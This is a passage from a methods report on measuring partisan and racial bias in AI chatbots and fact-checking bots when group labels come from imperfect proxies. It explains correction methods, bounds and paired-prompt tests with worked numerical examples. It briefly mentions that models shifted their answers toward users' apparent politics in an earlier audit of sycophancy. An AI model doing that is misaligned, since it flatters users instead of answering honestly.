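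For example, suppose each party writes 1,000 posts, of which 100 are false. Users request checks on 5% of each party's true posts, 20% of Republicans' false posts and 10% of Democrats' false posts. The bots then receive 65 Republican posts, 20 of them false, and 55 Democratic posts, 10 of them false. Perfectly accurate bots would rate 31% of the Republican posts they receive and 18% of the Democratic ones inaccurate, although the same share of each party's posts was false.

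Who chooses the posts affects the result. In Wack and Warren's study of requests to Grok from January and February 2026, Grok rated as true 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict. By comparison, 27.3% of the Community Notes written on posts in the sample said the post was not misleading, and professional fact-checkers, who choose their own claims, rated 8% of those claims true. Counting requests instead of posts lowered Grok's figure to 46.9%, presumably because false posts attracted more requests each. If the most-queried false posts came mainly from Republicans, counting requests would widen the gap between the parties.

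Some people also tag Grok to mock a post they already believe is false. Wack and Warren used a language model to sort the requests, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no question. Leaving these out raised the share of posts rated true only slightly, to 53.2%, but they didn't break this down by party. If users mock one party more than the other, the effect on a partisan comparison could be larger.

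Requests for Community Notes show a different pattern from requests to the bots. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 98,685 posts for which at least five users had asked for a note. On a scale from −1 for Democrats to +1 for Republicans, the posts' authors averaged −0.035, which is close to balanced. Posts from the Republican end of the scale had about 11% higher odds of receiving a note than those from the Democratic end, after adjustment for topic, estimated misleadingness and other features. Note writers may be slightly more inclined to target Republicans, or the adjustment may have missed real differences in accuracy. But Chuai and colleagues could assign a party score to only 45.8% of the posts' authors, so even this comparison leaves out more than half of them.

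Most of the Community Notes evidence also comes from different posts than the bot evidence. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those that receive notes, and 84.4% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had no note. A real difference in accuracy remains the best-supported explanation for the direction of the bots' ratings, but its size among the posts users ask about is unknown.

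An auditor could separate the explanations by drawing posts at random from each party's accounts, having fact-checkers judge them without knowing who wrote them, and giving the same posts to both bots. The fact-checkers' verdicts would show whether one party's posts were less accurate, and the bots' mistakes would show whether they treated the parties differently. Comparing the random posts with those that users had asked about would show how much users' choice of posts contributed to the difference between the parties.

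## Correcting for bad labels and reporting what remains uncertain

An auditor can correct for wrong labels, but every correction needs extra information or an assumption. The most useful information is a validation sample, in which people have both a proxy label and a trusted one. Auditors who can't get one can still make a correction if they have reliable probabilities of group membership. Those who have neither can't correct the result, but they can report how wrong it might be.

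### Undoing the mixing

A validation sample should be a random draw from everyone in the audit, including people the proxy couldn't label. The auditor can draw extra members of a small group, as long as the analysis gives each of them less weight. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends covering every subgroup the analysis will compare, keeping the sample out of prompts and training data, and deciding in advance how accurate the labels need to be. It also warns that the trusted labels used to check the proxy can be wrong. If 5% of them are wrong at random, a two-group label with a true precision of 80% will appear to have a precision of 77%.

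Once the auditor knows the precision of each label, simple algebra can undo the mixing. In the yes-or-no example, 69.2% of people labelled liberal and 46% of those labelled conservative said yes, and the labels had precisions of 0.98 and 0.60. If *y*(L) and *y*(C) are the true percentages, then

$$0.98\,y(L) + 0.02\,y(C) = 69.2$$

$$0.40\,y(L) + 0.60\,y(C) = 46$$

Multiplying the first equation by 30 and subtracting the second leaves 29 *y*(L) = 2,030, so *y*(L) is 70%. Putting 70 into the second equation gives 30% for *y*(C). For any two groups, the solution is

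$$\mu(A) = \frac{\pi(B)\,m(A) - [1-\pi(A)]\,m(B)}{\pi(A)+\pi(B)-1}$$

and the same with A and B swapped. If a question has several possible answers, the auditor repeats the calculation for each one.

The table shows the effect of misjudging the conservative label's precision by five points. The last column is the lean the auditor would report for a model that outputs "yes" half the time and so has no lean.

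| Assumed precision | Liberals who say yes | Conservatives who say yes | Reported lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 70.1% | 26.3% | Liberal, 0.036 |
| 0.60 (correct) | 70.0% | 30.0% | None |
| 0.65 | 69.9% | 33.1% | Conservative, 0.030 |

Either mistake leaves a much smaller false lean than making no correction, which gave 0.152. But a lean of 0.03 is weak evidence of a real lean if the auditor doesn't know the precision to within five points. Estimating it that closely, with 95% confidence, takes trusted labels for about 370 people labelled conservative.

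The correction also magnifies sampling error. Because the formula divides by 0.58, the margin of error on the gap between the groups becomes 1.7 times as wide. The auditor can rule out any assumed precision below about 0.35, because the formula would then give a negative percentage of conservatives who agree.

The correction assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their real group, and it can make the estimate worse when they aren't. In the North Carolina insurance data, the gap between Black and white voters was $2.66 a month by self-reported race and $3.42 by inferred race. The inferred labels had precisions of 0.74 and 0.86, so an auditor correcting for the mislabelling would divide $3.42 by 0.60 (0.74 + 0.86 − 1) and report $5.70, more than twice the true gap.

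One remedy is to estimate the error rates separately for each outcome, using a version of the formula that Zhu and colleagues provide. An auditor studying anger would estimate how often the method mislabels angry liberals, calm liberals, and so on, then correct for those errors separately in the angry and calm tweets. Because this splits the validation sample, each error rate is estimated from fewer people.

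### Combining a few trusted labels with many proxy labels

Auditors can also skip the error rates and measure directly how far the proxy moves the final result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this for outcomes that a machine-learning model has predicted. To estimate an average, they take the average prediction over a large dataset and subtract the average error found in a small hand-checked sample:

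$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i) - y_i\big]$$

where *f* is the prediction, *y* is the trusted value, *N* is the size of the large dataset and *n* is the size of the checked sample.

Suppose a classifier labels 55% of 100,000 tweets angry. On another 500 tweets, it labels 56% angry, while people label 48% angry. The classifier is 8 points too high on the checked tweets, so subtracting 8 from 55 gives an estimate of 47% for the large dataset. If the classifier wrongly labeled 12% of the checked tweets angry and missed anger in another 4%, the estimate's 95% margin of error is 3.4 points. Using only the 500 human labels, the margin would be 4.4 points, and people would have to check about 300 more tweets to reduce it to 3.4.

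The method works no matter how bad the classifier is, although a bad one saves little labour. Both sets of tweets must come from the same population, and the classifier must not have been trained on either. *PPI++* (2023) automatically sets how much the method relies on the predictions, so the result is essentially never less precise than one based on the trusted labels alone.

In that example the predicted variable was the outcome, anger. In a group alignment audit it is the group, which is an explanatory variable, so the original method doesn't carry over automatically. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* that *PPI++* can fail in a regression when an explanatory variable is predicted. The method minimises a corrected error function, which may then lack the bowl shape that the method's guarantee depends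 on.

Kluger and colleagues instead use an estimator they call Predict-Then-Debias, which corrects the final answer:

$$\hat\theta = \hat\gamma_{\text{rest}} + \big(\hat\theta_{\text{val}} - \hat\gamma_{\text{val}}\big)$$

γ is the result with proxy labels, θ is the result with trusted labels, "val" is the validation sample and "rest" is everyone else. Suppose an auditor of the insurance data obtained self-reported race for a few thousand voters. Among those voters, the gap was $2.70 using self-reported race and $3.45 using inferred race (both figures are invented). Among everyone else, the gap was $3.42 using inferred race. The corrected gap is 3.42 + (2.70 − 3.45) = $2.67, which is almost exactly right. The auditor didn't have to assume anything about who was mislabelled.

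This also corrects for people the proxy leaves out, as long as the validation sample includes them. The trusted result then covers quiet liberals and conservatives as well as vocal ones, and the bracket measures the combined effect of missing people and wrong labels.

Kluger and colleagues tested Predict-Then-Debias on house-price data, where satellite images had supplied predictions of night-time light and road density. They drew 10,000 samples of 40,000 records and kept accurate measurements of every variable for only 1,500 records in each sample. Treating the predictions as accurate measurements consistently overestimated the effect of night-time light. Using only the 1,500 complete records was right on average but so noisy that it sometimes did worse. Predict-Then-Debias was approximately right on average and less noisy than using the complete records alone. Kluger and colleagues compute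 confidence intervals with a bootstrap and give a version for clustered samples, which suits tweets because labelling errors cluster by user.

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Naoki Egami and colleagues developed, corrects each record before the analysis begins. The researcher chooses at random which records to check and knows each record's chance *p* of being chosen. A record that nobody checks keeps its predicted value *f*. A checked record with true value *y* becomes

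$$f + \frac{y - f}{p}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a calm tweet a score of 0.9 for anger when the correct score is 0, and each tweet has a 1 in 20 chance of being checked by a person. The score stays at 0.9 if nobody checks the tweet and becomes 0.9 + 20 × (0 − 0.9) = −17.1 if somebody does. A score of −17.1 makes no sense for a single tweet, but nineteen scores of 0.9 and one of −17.1 average exactly 0. The researcher then analyses the adjusted scores as usual.

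The simple adjustment above is for outcomes, but DSL also works with predicted explanatory variables, according to *LLMs for Social Science*, a set of lecture slides that cites a 2024 preprint by Egami and colleagues. DSL should therefore be usable for group labels too.

All these methods are harder to apply to people than to tweets. Researchers can check any randomly selected tweet, but a person selected for a survey may not answer. If angry conservatives ignore the questionnaire, the validation sample no longer represents the audit's population, and the corrected result will be biased too. Small groups are another problem. If the validation sample includes only 40 conservatives, the corrected figure for conservatives will be very uncertain, however many tweets the audit covers.

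### Using probabilities directly

Some auditors have no trusted labels but have calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of being Black are Black. Auditors can use these probabilities in two ways without assigning each person to a single group, and the two methods can give very different answers.

In a hypothetical audit of 200 chatbot users, 100 have surnames that belong to Black people 80% of the time, and the other 100 have surnames that belong to Black people 20% of the time. All the users who aren't Black are white. The chatbot gives a full answer to 66 people in the first group and 84 in the second.

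One method counts each person partly in both groups, as Chen and colleagues did with mortgage applicants. The rate for Black users is then 0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 84 = 69.6%, the rate for white users is 80.4%, and the gap is 10.8 points. The other method is a regression on the probabilities, which here divides the 18-point difference between the sets by the 0.6 difference in probability and gives a gap of 30 points.

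Either could be right. If the chatbot responds only to surnames, Black and white users with the same surname get the same treatment, and the true gap is 10.8 points. If it ignores surnames but responds to dialect, it might give full answers to 60% of Black users and 90% of white users. That would produce the same 66% and 84%, but the true gap would be 30 points.

Chen and colleagues prove that partial counting is right when the outcome is unrelated to race among people with the same proxy evidence. For the regression, Kurbucz requires that the probability add no information about the outcome once race and any control variables are known. An auditor can't test either condition without trusted labels, so they have to choose a method based on how the system works. Partial counting suits a model that receives only a name and address, since the probabilities are based on the same evidence.

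### BIRDiE

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) develops a more elaborate form of the regression approach, called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE). BIRDiE takes BISG probabilities, which are based on surname and address, and assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. Under this assumption, white voters named Smith should be no more likely to register as Democrats than their white neighbours named Thomas.

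Under that assumption, the outcomes for each surname in an area are a mixture in known proportions:

$$P(y \mid g, s) = \sum_r P(y \mid r, g)\,P(r \mid g, s)$$

where *y* is the outcome, *g* the area, *s* the surname and *r* the race. The data supply the left side, BISG supplies the last term, and the auditor solves for the middle one. For the chatbot users, the equations are 0.8*b* + 0.2*w* = 66 and 0.2*b* + 0.8*w* = 84, so *b* is 60 and *w* is 90. This is undoing the mixing again, with surnames in place of labels. An area with hundreds of surnames and five racial groups gives hundreds of equations for five unknowns. BIRDiE fits them with a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0% and 100% and can let areas with few people borrow information from the rest.

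McCartan and colleagues tested this on a million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. The estimated gap was 24.1 points with partial counting, 32.5 with hard labels and 48.5 with BIRDiE, which was still too low but much closer. More precise addresses changed the estimates only slightly, so having well-calibrated probabilities seems to matter more than having probabilities close to 0 or 1.

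BIRDiE fails if decisions or responses depend on the surname itself, as when an employer rejects applicants because of their names or a chatbot responds differently depending on the name on file. If the chatbot's responses also depend on the user's writing, the assumption behind partial counting fails too, and neither method is reliable.

Broad racial categories are a problem here, as they are for BISG, because a surname can reveal national origin within a race. McCartan and colleagues suggest grouping surnames by national origin, adding the groups to the model and checking whether the result changes. Location can also cause bias when it affects credit approval. For such cases, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests estimating race from surnames alone, which gives a noisier result but avoids that bias.

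BISG needs tables of race by surname, which many countries don't have. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces them with lists of names associated with each group. The method performed as well as ordinary BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, and the paper also uses it to infer religious sect in Lebanon. Politics is harder because it is difficult to think of evidence of ideology that is unrelated to what an audit measures. The links people share and the politicians they follow reflect how strongly they feel, which also affects how angrily they write.

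### Reporting a range

The two true gaps in the chatbot example are among many that fit the same data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that this is usual when an auditor has one dataset linking proxies to outcomes and another linking proxies to race, but none linking race to outcomes. Those two datasets can't determine the size of the gap unless very strong conditions hold, and Kallus and colleagues recommend reporting every gap that fits them.

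The chatbot gave 150 full answers to 100 Black and 100 white users. At one extreme, every white user got one and Black users got the other 50, a gap of 50 points in favour of white users. At the other extreme, Black users got as many as possible, which is all 66 in the first set and 20 in the second. White users then got the other 64, a gap of 22 points in favour of Black users. The audit should therefore report a range from −22 to +50 points, which doesn't establish which group got better treatment.

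Better proxies narrow the range. Suppose the surnames were 95% and 5% Black, and the true rates were still 60% and 90%. The range would then run from 17 to 37 points, and the auditor could conclude, without assuming anything about how the chatbot reacts to surnames, that white users got more full answers. A mild assumption, such as a limit on how sharply treatment changes between similar neighbourhoods, can also narrow the range. Kallus and colleagues use this approach on mortgage decisions and on doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

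The range covers only the values of the gap that are consistent with the two datasets. Sampling error widens the range further, and the true gap may lie outside it if the probabilities are wrong.

### Finding the error rate that would reverse the result

A wide range may not much help a reader decide whether to believe a particular finding. The auditor can instead work out how bad the labels would have to be to reverse the finding, and the reader can judge whether the labels are likely to be that bad.

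Wrong labels can reverse the direction of a measured lean. In the yes-or-no example, the model that said yes 55% of the time scored 0.858 with people labelled liberal and 0.910 with people labelled conservative, a conservative lean of 0.052. If the liberal labels are all correct, real liberals are 14.2 percentage points from the model. The lean disappears if real conservatives are equally far away on the other side, saying yes 40.8% of the time. The mixing equation gives that figure when the conservative label has a precision of 82%, meaning that 82% of the people given it are conservative, so if more than about 18% of those labels are wrong, the model leans liberal instead. Labels based on follows could easily be that inaccurate, since the error rates given earlier imply a precision of only 68% for Republicans on a mostly Democratic platform.

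This calculation assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their real group. A stricter test drops that assumption. If 68% of tweets labelled conservative are angry and 50% of liberals' tweets are, at least 36% of the conservative labels would have to be wrong for mislabelling to explain the entire difference, even if every mislabelled tweet were angry. An auditor who knows that the precision is at least 0.70, meaning that at most 30% of those labels are wrong, can rule that explanation out, but only if the correctly labelled conservatives are typical of conservatives in general.

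### Repeating the audit with another proxy

If an audit's result is the same with labels from links as with labels from follows, it is less likely to depend on a quirk of one method. This agreement is weaker evidence if both methods make the same mistakes.

Suppose two proxies each sort people into two groups with 80% accuracy. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of people, and 94% of those shared labels are correct. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on everyone, but only 80% of the shared labels are correct. A survey of the same users would therefore be a better check on link labels than a text classifier trained on those labels, which would probably repeat many of their errors.

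With three proxies, an auditor may be able to estimate the error rates without any trusted labels. Three two-way labels produce eight possible patterns, such as "liberal, liberal, conservative", and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent equations. There are also seven unknowns, one base rate and two error rates for each of the three proxies. Zhu and colleagues solve the equations separately for each output of the model under audit, so the error rates can differ between outputs. They report that the method works even with weak proxies, including some on the COMPAS data that were only about 69% accurate.

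The three proxies must make independent errors among people who truly belong to the same group, which is hard to arrange. The study of Community Notes by Renault and colleagues had three labels for each person, but two came from the accounts people followed, so the same misleading follow could affect both. Disagreement between proxies is often more useful than agreement because it shows that the finding depends on the choice of label. An auditor should look for a second proxy that would probably err in the opposite direction.

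### Tests that label nobody

Some tests of political bias avoid having to label people by comparing requests instead. Anthropic and OpenAI have used such tests since 2025. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests for the same task from opposing sides, such as an essay in favour of stricter voter identification laws and an essay against them. Another model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough, whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether the first model refused either request. OpenAI's test asks about each topic in several wordings, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and a grader looks for faults such as stating a personal opinion or presenting only one side.

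These tests don't classify people by surname or by averaging their links, so they don't misclassify anyone or leave out the quiet majority of users. The auditor also controls the wording, can repeat the test on every new model and can publish the prompts. These tests are better than any comparison with Twitter users for a company that wants to know whether its model will argue both sides of a question equally well.

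But the test can't show whose opinions the model shares. A model could write two excellent essays about abortion and still answer like a liberal when a survey asks for its view. The test also can't show how well the model serves conservatives. Most of their requests have nothing to do with politics, and their political questions may not resemble the test's prompts. Measuring how well the model serves them requires knowing which users are conservative.

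Choosing the pairs takes judgement too. An essay denying that humans are causing global warming can't reasonably be as strong as one affirming it, though essays for and against voter identification can be equally strong. Like the people who judged slant, a grader who expects both answers to be equally strong may penalise accuracy. If the grader is a language model with a lean, it may treat that lean as neutral. The auditor can check this by asking people their party directly and having members of both parties grade a sample of the answers.

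The wording of a request may also suggest who is asking, and such cues shifted models' answers in the earlier audit of sycophancy. When a model answers two slanted prompts differently, a paired test can't show whether the difference comes from the model's own political slant or from its adjustment to the user's apparent politics.

### What an audit should report

A reader needs the following to judge a comparison between groups:

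- the trait the audit is about, the evidence used for it, the date of that evidence, and the exact rule and cut-offs that turned it into labels
- the coverage for each group, with whatever is known about the people who got no label
- the precision and recall of each group's label, with margins of error, the source of the trusted labels and whether the validation sample included unlabelled people
- the number of people as well as posts in each group, and which of the two the averages count
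- the score expected from sampling noise alone, especially for small groups
- the result before and after any correction, with the assumption behind the correction
- the result with a second proxy, and any reason to think the two share errors
- the range of results consistent with the data, or the error rate at which the main finding would reverse
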